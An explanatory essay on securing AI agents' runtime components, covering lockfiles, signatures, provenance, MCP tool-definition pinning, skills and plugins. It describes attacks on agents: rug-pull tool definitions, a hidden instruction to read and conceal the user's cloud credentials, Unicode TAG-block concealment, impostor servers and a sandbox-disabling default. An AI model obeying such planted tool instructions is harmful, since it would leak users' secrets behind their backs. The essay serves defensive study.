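# Pinning and provenance for the components an AI agent uses at runtime

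## Agent components and the practices that secure software dependencies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result. Its operator usually writes only a small part of what it uses. The model comes from a laboratory, and the tools, instructions and documents come from companies, volunteers and strangers. A component is anything the agent loads or calls that its operator did not write. Some components are on the operator's disk before the agent starts work, and the agent finds others while it works.

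Ordinary programs also use code written by outsiders, and software supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with the risk. An attacker who alters one popular library reaches every program that installs it, without having to alter those programs directly. Most of the defences involve recording exactly what somebody approved and checking, before use, that what arrived matches it.

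### Installing one package

Suppose a developer needs a JavaScript library for handling dates. In her project's package.json file, she lists the library's name and a range of acceptable versions, such as 2.3 up to 3.0. She then runs npm, the standard installer for JavaScript. npm looks up the name in its registry, a public catalogue where people find components to install, and resolves it to version 2.4.1, the newest in the range. It then downloads a compressed file and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function derives from the file's bytes. Any change to the bytes changes the digest, and with a modern hash function such as SHA-512, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

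npm writes the result into a lockfile. In the format that npm's *package-lock.json* page documents, an entry holds the exact version, the address the file came from and the digest. Such an entry is a pin, a record of the exact version or digest that somebody approved, and the lockfile holds one for every dependency, including the libraries that the date library itself needs. When a colleague installs the project a month later, npm no longer picks a version. It reads 2.4.1 from the lockfile, fetches that file, computes the digest afresh and stops if the two digests differ. For automated systems npm offers a stricter command, npm ci, which exits with an error when the lockfile and package.json disagree and never rewrites either of them.

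Pinning a dependency to an exact version and digest blocks two attacks. Replacing the file behind version 2.4.1 changes its digest, so it no longer matches the pin, and a malicious version 2.4.2 does not reach projects still pinned to 2.4.1.

A lockfile is weakest when a developer first adds a library, because the digest it records describes whatever the registry served that day, and she has nothing to compare it with. Engineers call this arrangement trust on first use. A client accepts what it receives at first contact, remembers it, and treats any later difference as suspect. SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote machines, handles servers' keys the same way. The Go programming language reduces this weakness with a public log of digests, which, according to *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), exposes an author who alters a version after publishing it.

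A signature also protects part of the first download. It is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a private key approved certain bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The npm registry signs a short string containing the package's name, version and digest. npm's *About registry signatures* describes the threat as an attacker who controls a mirror or proxy of the registry and swaps the file on its way to the developer. That attacker can supply a digest that matches the false file but cannot sign it with the registry's key. Developers must run a separate command after installing to check the signature, as npm's *Verifying registry signatures* explains, so those who never run it are not protected.

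### Evidence about keys, builds and contents

A signature is only trustworthy if its signing key is secret. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to help update systems withstand the theft of a signing key, partly by requiring several keys to sign. TUF's *Overview* also lists version numbers and an expiry date among the contents of its signed metadata. These protect against attacks that use only authentic files. TUF's *Security* page describes rollback attacks, in which the attacker serves an old release with known vulnerabilities, and freeze attacks, in which the attacker keeps serving the current release after a fix comes out so that the user never learns of it.

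Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets people sign software without keeping a long-lived private key. As Sigstore's *Overview* explains, the signer's software creates a key pair, and a certificate authority binds the public key to an identity such as an email address or an automated build. The software discards the private key after one signature. A public, append-only log named Rekor records the digest, the signature and the certificate, so anyone can check whether somebody else has signed in their name.

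None of this shows what the package was made from. A thief with the date library's publishing password can upload a file unrelated to the public source code, and the registry will sign it. Provenance is evidence of who published a component, from what source and by what process. It usually takes the form of an attestation, a signed statement about the component. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced attestations for npm packages built on GitHub's build service, and its sample links the SHA-512 digest of one package version to a source repository and a set of build instructions. That link can break if the repository disappears or goes private, in which case the package's web page shows an error, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*.

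SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge such evidence. In its *Build* track, level 0 provides no guarantees, and level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 addresses tampering after the build by requiring a hosted build platform to sign the provenance. Level 3 addresses tampering during the build by requiring the platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Papers that describe four levels above level 0 use an older version of SLSA.

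Even at level 3 the user relies on the build platform. A reproducible build removes much of that reliance. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible when any party with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. Reproducible Builds argues that if a compromised build machine or a developer under threat adds malicious code to the finished program without changing the public source, several parties who rebuild the program and compare digests will notice. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* entry uses a separate term, verified reproducible build, for a build that somebody independent has reproduced. Making a build reproducible takes work because a stray timestamp or a change in the order of parallel steps is enough to alter the bytes. Go's developers removed ten such sources of variation from their toolchain, and *Reproducible builds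 in language package managers* reports that one outsider, Andrew Ayer, has independently verified more than 2,672 builds of the toolchain, all of which matched.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a system. It does not stop attacks by itself, and is mainly useful when somebody discovers a vulnerability in a library and thousands of organisations need to know whether they run it. The 2026 edition of CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in more than a dozen countries, added each component's digest to the expected fields. An SBOM author who has no access to a component's executable file should mark its digest as unknown.

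### One agent task and what it loads

An engineer might ask a coding agent to find out why the checkout page crashed last night, fix it, and write a one-page PDF report.

A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, tools, commands or scripts for an agent, and it starts up before the model reads anything. In an August 2026 guide to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Red Hat describes hooks, which are shell commands from the plugin that run at the start of every session with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

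The agent also has a skill for PDF files. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for an agent to follow. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of each installed skill in the system prompt, which the model reads before the conversation. It opens the rest of the folder when a task needs it. Anthropic uses a PDF skill as its example when explaining this scheme.

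The agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for everything outside the conversation. MCP is the common protocol through which agents list and call tools offered by separate servers. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is any program that offers tools, whether it runs locally or remotely. The engineer's agent uses the two example servers from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*: a filesystem server on her own machine, and a remote server that Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs on its own platform.

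The agent then sends the request to a hosted model, which picks a Sentry tool and gets back the error report. The agent reads the relevant source files through the filesystem server. It finds an unfamiliar library in the error message, so it searches the web, opens a page about the library, and edits the code accordingly. Finally, it reads the full PDF skill, runs one of its scripts, and produces the report.

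| Component | Fixed before the run | Fetched during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's name | Every answer, from whatever the provider is running at that moment |
| Local MCP server (filesystem) | The program, if the operator installed a chosen version | Its tool list and results, which the installed program generates |
| Remote MCP server (Sentry) | The address | Tool definitions and results, from code the operator never receives |
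| PDF skill | The whole folder | Anything its instructions tell the agent to download |
| Plugin | The installed files, until the next update | Whatever its scripts or remote servers supply |
| Web page | Nothing | The address and the text |

When the model reads something matters less than the table may suggest. The agent opens the PDF skill late in the job, but the skill's files were on disk from the start, so the operator could have recorded their digest. By contrast, a local server described as installed may be a fresh download if its configuration starts it through npx, npm's tool for running packages directly, without a version number.

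Skills and plugins come from their own registries, usually called marketplaces. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* describes a catalogue with version tracking and automatic updates. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, requires no review or signature before publication; users install a skill with one command, and it runs with the agent's full privileges.

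Package managers have recently moved toward stricter defaults. Since version 12, npm refuses dependencies that point to a git repository or an arbitrary web address unless the user opts in, and it blocks install scripts that the project has not approved. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code plugin entry can point to a git repository on any host, a zip file, an npm package, or a directory that a command generates on the user's machine.

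Sources disagree about whether these plugins are pinned. Red Hat's guide says updates come with no version pin or content hash, so a user who reinstalls gets whatever is on the main branch at the time. Anthropic's documentation, however, says a catalogue entry can name a specific git commit, whose identifier is itself a hash, and Anthropic pins every plugin in its community marketplace this way. Most likely, pins are available, but each catalogue's maintainer decides whether to use them.

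### How a tool reaches the model

The program that runs the agent, which MCP calls the host, creates one client for each server. The client sends a tools/list request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. Each definition consists mainly of a name, a description and an input format. The *Architecture overview* gives the example of a tool named weather_current, which is described as getting current weather for any location worldwide and takes a required location and an optional choice of units. The host merges the definitions from all its servers into one list and puts them in the model's context, the text that the model works from. Hosts with very many tools can load definitions as needed.

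The model selects a tool based on its definition, without access to the code behind it. When it selects weather_current, for example, the client sends a tools/call request with that name and arguments such as San Francisco and imperial units, and the host adds the server's reply to the conversation. The request doesn't refer to the definition the model was given, so a server could run different code today than it did yesterday under the same name, and the exchange would look identical.

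Definitions can change as well. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's tool set change over time and differ with the caller's authorisation. Servers "should" announce changes, a weaker requirement than "must", and only clients that subscribe receive the announcements. The *Architecture overview* calls delivery "best effort" and recommends polling too. Its sample tool list carries a caching hint of five minutes, after which the client should treat the list as stale. Microsoft tells developers who connect to its documentation server not to hardcode tool names, because the protocol treats the set of tools as dynamic. A lockfile, by contrast, keeps an old version in place until somebody decides to change it.

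The specification's fields for a tool definition include no version number, digest or signature. A cautious client could still save the first list of tools it receives and compare later lists with it, which would again be trust on first use. Without a check of this kind, a user who reads and approves a server's tools has approved them only as they were at that time.

Any change in a component after its approval is drift. Most drift is presumably harmless, such as a bug fix or a clearer description. A harmful change after approval is a rug pull, a term from cryptocurrency fraud, where promoters attract investors to a project and then vanish with the money. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) uses the term for developers who publish an MCP server and modify its tool definitions after installation to steal data. The developer of a remote server can do this without releasing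 anything. As Red Hat points out, changing what the server returns takes no commit to the plugin's repository, so nobody reviews the change.

The developer with the date library could list her dependencies before her program ran, and she had a file for each. The engineer with the crashed checkout page could not have named the web page in advance, and she never has a copy of the code behind the Sentry tools. Her agent relies on discovery at runtime, which means it finds or chooses components during the run, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Which of the practices that secure ordinary software still work for an agent's components, and where do they fail because of discovery at runtime?

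## What each practice guarantees, and what it assumes

A check on a component could establish that its bytes match those somebody approved, that a known party published it, or that it behaves as expected. Operators usually care about the behaviour, but the practices that secure ordinary software mostly establish the first two.

| Practice | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
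|---|---|---|
| Pin or lockfile | The bytes match the ones on record | Who made them, and what they do |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these bytes | Whether the key holder is honest or careful |
| Provenance | A named build process produced the bytes from a named source | Whether the source, or code running inside the build, is malicious |
| Reproducible build | The bytes follow from the public source | Whether the source is malicious |
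| SBOM | The system contains these components, by its author's account | Whether any of them is safe |

A signature covers every byte of a release, including any malicious ones. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a validly signed document-reading tool with a hidden routine that leaks text from earlier calls. Similarly, npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code, and GitHub's *artifact attestations* leaves users to decide which sources and builders to accept.

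Even a user with a strict policy can accept a bad package. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with cryptographically valid provenance. As SLSA (2026) explains, they planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later restored, and that code stole the token that identified the build to Sigstore. The attestations named the right repository and workflow, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. SLSA level 3 requires the build platform to isolate builds from one another, which this platform did not do. If the build was reproducible, anyone who rebuilt the packages elsewhere and compared the bytes would have noticed a difference.

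None of these practices shows what a component does. Someone has to review that separately, by reading the code or trying it out. A pin then lets them reuse the review, because if the bytes are the same as last month, last month's review still applies. This inference depends on four assumptions.

1. The list of components is complete before the run.
2. The party that does the checking holds the bytes it checks.
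3. The bytes that run are the bytes that party checked.
4. The bytes determine the behaviour.

An ordinary date library meets all four fairly well, so developers rarely have to think about them.

### Complete lists and bytes in hand

npm can write a lockfile because it works out every dependency before the program starts. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents' supply chains, contrasts this with an agent that has to book a trip to a conference in Berlin. The agent searches the web for hotels and finds a blog, which claims that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside service. The blog and the service now both influence the booking, and nobody could have put either in a lockfile beforehand.

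An operator can restore a complete list by forbidding any component not on it, but then the agent can't use new components it finds at runtime. The alternative, trust on first use, lets the agent use them without prior approval.

Lists for packaged software can also be incomplete. A lockfile protects the application it belongs to, but a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the people who install it, as He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) point out in *Pinning Is Futile*. An operator who starts a local MCP server through npx with an exact version number has therefore usually pinned only the server itself. npm still picks the newest acceptable versions of its dependencies. The GitHub projects that He and colleagues sampled had a median of 11 direct production dependencies and 150 indirect ones.

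A user can easily keep the exact bytes of a local server but can't do so for a remote one. People often miss this difference. Gaire and colleagues cite a complaint that the term "MCP server" covers both local programs and remote services, which misleads users about what each can reach. If a remote server's tool definitions match a client's saved copy, that shows only that the description is the same.

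*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, recommends that server operators sign their tool manifests. Signed manifests would stop an outsider from altering a description in transit. The provider could still sign one description and run any program behind it, unless the machine had hardware that could prove which program was running.

Hosted models are in the same position as remote servers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. According to the paper, users had no earlier version to go back to and no public list of changes.

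### Time of check and time of use

Operating systems have long had time-of-check to time-of-use bugs, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. For example, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, but the user replaces the file with a link to the password file before the program opens it. The standard fix is to make the check and the use a single step that nothing can interrupt.

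Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the same pattern in agents. They labelled 66 office tasks from an existing benchmark by hand and found 56 in which a later tool call relies on something an earlier call has read, such as a calendar entry. In a simulated Slack workspace, the average gap between the two calls was 1.7 seconds, and merging the calls into one cut it to 0.07 seconds. Nobody attacked the agents during the gap, so these numbers measure only the opportunity for an attack.

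Months can pass between checking an agent's component and using it. npm compares digests when it installs a package but not each time the program starts, so anything that can write to the package's folder can change the code after installation. Skills are more exposed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content. The agent reads the instructions and scripts from disk without comparing them with what the user approved, so the approval also covers any changes someone makes later.

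An attacker may not need to edit the skill. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep, in which a skill's Python script named a library without a version number. A common Python tool, uv, fetched the newest release each time the script ran, without notifying the user. The attacker could wait for the review to finish and then publish a malicious release of the library. A more careful review of the skill would not have caught the malicious code, because it did not exist yet.

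For files, the fix is similar to the one used in operating systems. Each time the agent loads a component, it can compute the digest from a copy that no other program can alter, and the script can specify the exact versions of its libraries. Remote tools have no equivalent fix, even if the client compares definitions immediately before each call.

### When the same bytes behave differently

A program's behaviour depends on its bytes and on whatever it reads while running. Skills show this most clearly, because a skill is largely text for a model to interpret. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. A skill's author can list the tools it may use. Claude Code applies that list when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. A reviewer who tested the skill in one program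 could therefore be wrong about how it behaves in another, even if every digest matches. Many skills also send the agent elsewhere for instructions. In a survey that Li and colleagues cite, 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources.

Downloaded weights come closer to meeting the assumption, because the same weights, run with the same software and settings, behave much the same apart from deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. But people cannot work out that behaviour by reading the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained artifacts on this basis from artifacts such as scripts, whose behaviour people can work out by reading them. A matching digest means that last month's tests still apply to the model, but those tests may have missed something. The digest also does not show how the model was trained, and nobody can confirm an account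 of the training by repeating it, because training is not reproducible bit for bit.

The following example involves all four assumptions. An operator installs a local weather server. She pins the server and all its libraries by digest, verifies the signature and the provenance, and reads the code, which is short. The server takes a city's name, sends it to a weather company's service, and returns the reply to the agent. She configures the host to check the digest at every start.

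A month later the company switches its service from Fahrenheit to Celsius. On a mild day the agent receives a temperature of 20 degrees, reads it as Fahrenheit and advises a traveller to pack for snow. Later, somebody takes over the service and adds to each forecast an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. After both changes, the digest still matches, the signature is still valid and the tool's definition is the same as when she approved it.

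The operator holds the server's bytes, and those bytes are the ones that run, but the assumption that they determine the server's behaviour fails. One could equally say that her list was incomplete, because it left out the weather service, which was also a component. Adding the service would not solve the problem, because she does not hold its code and cannot pin it, so a different assumption would fail instead.

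The pin still helps here, because the local program whose code she read only passes text along and cannot start reading her files by itself. Whoever controls the weather service can change only that text, so the remaining danger is in what the model does with it. A pin gives less protection when a server downloads part of its own program at startup. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its core code from an outside host, where an attacker replaces it after approval. A reviewer should therefore check whether a pinned server fetches data or code.

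### Six components against the four assumptions

| Component | List complete before the run | Checker holds the bytes | Checked bytes are what runs | Bytes determine behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local packaged server | Yes, if the pins cover its libraries | Yes | Yes, if the host checks at every start | Only if it relies on nothing outside |
| Remote server | The address, but not the tools | No, only definitions and results | The operator cannot tell | No, the definitions do not fix what the server does |
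| Skill that links to outside pages | The folder, but not the pages | The folder only | For the folder, if the agent checks before reading | No |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software loads the checked file | Largely, with the same software and settings |
| Hosted model | The name only | No | The user cannot tell | No, the name does not fix what the provider runs |
| Retrieved page | No | Once the agent has fetched it | Yes, if the agent reads the saved copy | The text is fixed, but models may react to it differently |

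The table's entries follow from definitions, but evidence could show them to be wrong. If the top row is right, a fully pinned local server that contacts nothing outside should keep giving the same answers to the same questions, while one that contacts an outside service may change its answers even though its digest stays the same. Comparing saved tool definitions should fail to catch a remote server that changes only its behaviour. Attackers are likely to reach users of pinned components mostly through the first installation, an update that users accept, or something the component fetches.

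Some early evidence supports this. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, and 7 of the tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. Three of the seven changed after being reinstalled at the same versions, which is consistent with a change in the unpinned libraries they depend on, although other causes are possible.

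A "no" in the table means that the practice does nothing to prevent a failure, but does not show how often that failure happens. A remote server that its provider never changes is as stable as a pinned one, but the operator has no way of knowing whether it has changed. The failure rate has to be measured, and public records are of limited help. The MCP registry does not keep versions of tool definitions, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out, so researchers who want to detect changed behaviour have to query the servers themselves.

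### Pinning also holds back fixes

A pin blocks every change, including security fixes. He et al. estimated the effect by simulation, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. They made a second version of each with all its direct dependencies pinned, then had npm resolve both versions at five dates across a year. Pinning raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78.

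Pinning direct dependencies reduced the average number of dependencies through which a malicious update could arrive automatically only from 432 to 428, because indirect dependencies can still update automatically. In projects with about 500 dependencies or more, pinning increased this exposure, which He and colleagues attribute to the way npm resolves versions.

"Futile" is too strong for pinning in general. The simulation pinned direct dependencies without a lockfile and assumed that nobody updated anything by hand for a year. An application with a lockfile freezes its indirect dependencies as well. The result does apply to the MCP server started through npx, which has no lockfile of its own. He et al. propose letting packages pass all their pins on to those who install them. In their model, doing this for 100 well-chosen packages cut the spread of malicious updates by up to 75%, compared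 with nearly 30% under npm's present rules.

One way to handle the conflict is to review each update before accepting it. This works for a handful of components, but few teams will read new releases of 150 libraries. Many therefore use a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which detects new releases and proposes updates for a person to approve. Bots keep pins up to date, but they can also spread an attack. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which third-party automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

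The installer or the bot can also apply a waiting period, or cooldown, ignoring any release younger than a few days in the hope that somebody will discover a malicious one in that time. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for the idea in 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. The sample is small and can only include attacks that somebody discovered. Of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied, 135 had adopted Dependabot's waiting period by April 2026, most commonly set to seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default for everyone.

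*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) questions whether delaying updates really solves the problem of malicious packages, and *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that those who wait rely on others to install the bad release first and suffer for it. The free-rider objection is strong if victims discover most malicious releases, but much weaker if security companies find them by scanning the registry, which they can do before anyone installs them.

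Waiting also delays fixes, so Dependabot exempts security updates from the waiting period. This is probably the best compromise available for packages, but it requires that someone has reported the vulnerability being fixed and that releases have dates. The package managers whose registries already published release times were the quickest to add waiting periods.

A local server or a plugin pinned to a commit can use the same arrangement, but a remote server can't, because its users have no older version to stay on. When the provider changes the program, every agent that calls it gets the change immediately, whether it is a security fix or a rug pull.

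## Designs for pinning and signing tools and skills

An operator cannot keep a remote server's old program running, but her client can save the old tool definitions and refuse any that differ until she has read them. Some published designs do only this. Others add signatures so the client can also check who wrote a definition, and a few extend lockfiles to cover servers and skills.

### Pinning one tool definition

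Pinning a definition takes six steps.

1. The client sends a tools/list request and receives the server's definitions.
2. It puts each definition in a standard form, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically and removing optional spaces.
3. It computes a digest of the result, usually with the hash function SHA-256.
4. It shows the definition to the user and, if she approves, stores the digest.
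5. Whenever it lists the tools again, it repeats steps 2 and 3 and compares the new digest with the stored one.
6. If they differ, it blocks the tool, shows her what changed and asks again.

The second step is necessary because JSON, the text format that MCP uses, allows the same fields in any order, and a different order would change the digest. The definition below is in standard form and is shortened from an example in Rashidi (2026), *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*.

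```json
{"description":"Lists files in a directory. Returns names only.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"path":{"type":"string"}},"required":["path"],"type":"object"},"name":"list_dir"}
```

Suppose the maintainer improves the tool and changes the second sentence to "Returns names and sizes." The name and input format stay the same, but the new digest looks nothing like the old one. The client blocks list_dir, shows the user the old and new sentences, and stores the new digest if she accepts. To show the old sentence, the client needs a saved copy of the old definition, because nobody can recover the text from a digest.

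In Rashidi's own version of the example, the server adds an instruction to the description telling the agent to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials, pass them to another tool and hide this from the user. The digest changes just as it does after the harmless edit, so the user has to read the new text to tell the two apart.

Harmless edits probably cause most of the prompts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine update from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 that rewords three descriptions and sets off an alert for each. When a change comes with a new version number, it recommends sending the change to an approval queue instead of security staff. That should reduce the number of alerts staff receive, but somebody still has to read the queue, because an attacker can also raise the version number.

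The client also has to record which server a pin belongs to. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project that tests pinning on real MCP traffic, jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that reported the first one's name and offered an identical definition. The client accepted the impostor when the pin was filed under the reported name, but not when it was filed under the command that the host uses to start the server. For a remote server, the client can file the pin under the web address instead. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification revision dated 28 July 2026, also warns clients not to rely on a server's reported name to tell servers apart.

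### Choosing what to hash

An approval dialog often shows only a tool's name and description, so a developer might hash only those. jkelly-dev1 tested this choice against three others, using eight hostile changes that a pin should detect and three harmless ones that it should ignore. The results below are for digests computed after sorting the fields and resolving references within the input format.

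| Fields in the digest | Hostile changes caught, of 8 | False alarms, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| Every field the protocol defines | 6 | 1 |
| The whole definition as received | 7 | 1 |

A digest of the name and description misses some changes, including one that uses a feature new in the July revision. A server can mark a parameter with x-mcp-header, and the client then copies the parameter's value into a header of the web request, where proxies can read it. If the parameter is an access token, adding the mark exposes the token without changing the description. The specification advises server developers not to mark sensitive parameters, but a malicious developer can ignore the advice.

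Hashing the whole definition, rather than only the fields the protocol defines, also detects any extra fields a server adds. The official Python SDK drops unknown fields when it reads a definition, so a client has to compute the digest from the message as received to detect them.

Standardising the structure by sorting fields and resolving references cut the false alarms for whole definitions from three to one without losing any detections. Standardising the text as well, by removing invisible characters and collapsing spaces, got rid of the last false alarm, but the digest then missed a hostile change that inserts characters to reverse the order in which text appears on screen. Hashing the text exactly as it came is safer, though it causes an occasional prompt about spacing.

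In the eighth change, somebody edited a web document that the approved definition referred to for its input format. None of the 20 combinations of fields and standard forms detected this, because the definition itself stayed identical byte for byte. A client can refuse to pin definitions that refer to outside documents, or it can fetch and pin those documents too.

These scores depend on which eight changes the author picked, so they help in choosing which fields to pin but don't estimate how many real attacks a pin would stop. The project also tested whether changes in the overlooked fields affect a model, using 120 calls split evenly between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-terra, with six trials per condition. Most of the changes made no measurable difference. The exception was a change that added a parameter whose default value was an outside address for receiving data. Claude refused to act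 in all six trials. GPT called the tool in all six and included an argument that wasn't in the approved format, although it never filled in the outside address.

This is partly because many fields never reach the model. Anthropic's API accepts only a name, a description and an input format for each tool, so the host must discard the rest or copy it into the description. The test ran six trials per condition and could detect only large effects, but it suggests that the overlooked fields are more useful for misleading the person who approves a tool than for steering the model.

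### New tools and change notices

Pins made when a user approves a server don't cover tools the server adds later. If the client accepts new tools automatically, a server can pass review with harmless tools and then add a harmful one. jkelly-dev1's client refuses to call any tool without a pin. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that controls MCP traffic, also rejects automatic pinning as a security risk. In its design, an administrator approves each new digest, and each organisation decides whether to log, warn about or block a mismatch.

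This rule limits discovery at runtime, since the agent has to wait for a person before it can use a tool it has just found. It also causes some prompts about harmless changes. For example, a server may list more tools for a caller with more permissions, so a user's promotion at work could make it look as if the server had added tools.

The July revision makes tool lists easier to compare. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list may no longer vary between connections, and servers should return tools in a consistent order. But the list may still change over time, and the revision doesn't add digests or signatures for tool definitions.

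Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) makes a client's saved list stale as soon as the server announces a change, even if the server's caching hint has not expired. The client "SHOULD re-fetch" the list, but no rule requires it to compare the two versions, tell the user or ask for approval again. The specification's nearest safeguards are a recommendation that a person always be able to deny a tool call and a requirement that clients distrust a server's annotations, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, unless they trust the server.

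An attacker has no reason to announce a rug pull, so a client that pins definitions must keep requesting the tool list on its own. The server's caching hint suggests how often. jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a definition after its first listing and asked clients to treat each list as fresh for five minutes. The client made twelve decisions about calls, one every 30 seconds.

| Client's rule | Listings requested | Decisions made on an outdated approval |
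|---|---|---|
| Follow the server's hint | 2 | 9 |
| List again after one minute | 6 | 1 |
| List again before every call | 12 | 0 |

The server can request a cache lifetime much longer than five minutes, up to the software kit's limit of 24 hours. But Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, from the Python kit's documentation, lets the client decide whether to honour the hint. To guard against rug pulls, a client should set its own limit. If it uses only a handful of tools, checking them before each call is practical.

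SEP-1766, a proposal to require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool, would give clients a common way to compute and compare digests. Clients would still need their own records, because a dishonest server could publish a new digest along with its new definition. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, and is not in the July revision. The protocol's maintainers now plan two revisions a year, so the rules may change soon.

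### Text that the approver cannot see

Pinning assumes that the user approved the same text that the model reads. Rashidi's July 2026 study examines a way to break that assumption with the Unicode TAG block, a range of characters originally reserved for marking the language of a text. The block contains a counterpart for each ordinary Latin letter. For example, the counterpart of e (U+0065) is U+E0065. Common fonts have no shapes for these characters, so an approval dialog doesn't show them, but the host still passes them to the model.

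Rashidi built a malicious server whose formatting tool has the visible description "Formats code neatly." followed by a hidden instruction in TAG characters. The study's seven other attacks included a parameter description written to obtain the whole conversation, including any passwords, a default setting that switches off the agent's sandbox, a tool with the same name as a trusted one, and the change to list_dir described above. For each attack, a test client recorded whether the text reached the data a host would give the model, whether it got past a simple keyword filter, whether it was missing from a simulated approval view, and whether the protocol required a new approval.

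All eight texts arrived, and four got past the filter. Only the TAG attack was missing from the approval view. The protocol never required a new approval. Rashidi then repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building servers and got the same results with each: the official kit's low-level interface, its higher-level FastMCP interface, and a separate package also named fastmcp.

The agreement between the three libraries is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of them come from the same kit, and all three served the same attack texts to the same client and filter, so their results were unlikely to differ. The results do support the narrower claim that ordinary server software passes TAG characters through unchanged.

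The approval view was a function that deletes invisible characters, so it was bound to hide the TAG text. The study involved no people or commercial clients, and it did not test whether any model obeys an instruction written in TAG characters. The figure of one hidden attack in eight may also be too low for real dialogs. The requests for passwords and the unsafe default counted as visible because the view included the full input format, but a dialog that shows only names and descriptions would hide them too.

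A pin does not solve this problem. If the hidden text is present at the first approval, the client stores a digest of the definition with that text included, and the definition matches from then on. If the server adds the text later, a digest of the exact bytes will change, but the user may see two descriptions that look identical and conclude that the alert is a false alarm. Rashidi recommends that clients either show a visible placeholder for any character the font lacks, as web browsers do, or reject the definition. This takes little effort, and a client that pins definitions should do it before asking anyone to approve them.

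### Signatures on definitions and requests

A signature helps most when the client first encounters a tool or skill and has no earlier definition to compare it with. Who holds the signing key matters a great deal.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP in which the tool's provider holds the signing key. The provider signs the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version with a digest. It asks again if the version rises, or if the content changes while the version stays the same. This design combines a signature with the pinning procedure above.

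The client must get the provider's public key from a source it trusts. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the host application or keeping them in a trusted registry. In a variant that uses OAuth, a standard system for granting programs limited access, an identity provider issues a signed token for each version of a tool. A fake "TrustedSoft" tool then fails the signature check unless its maker steals a key or registers under a convincing name.

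ETDI is less effective against the provider itself. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool whose server starts searching the user's documents for financial information while still presenting itself as version 1.0. If the provider doesn't change the signed definition, every check passes. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a digest of the server's interface description, so that changing the interface requires a new version. But a provider can change what the code does without changing its interface, and the client relies on the provider to report the digest honestly.

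The paper's sample code also has a gap when a definition arrives with a lower version number than the approved one. The code logs a warning and leaves the response to local policy. If that policy only warns, a dishonest provider could sign a harmful definition as version 0.9 and avoid the approval prompt. A client should treat any version it has not approved as new, whether its number is higher or lower.

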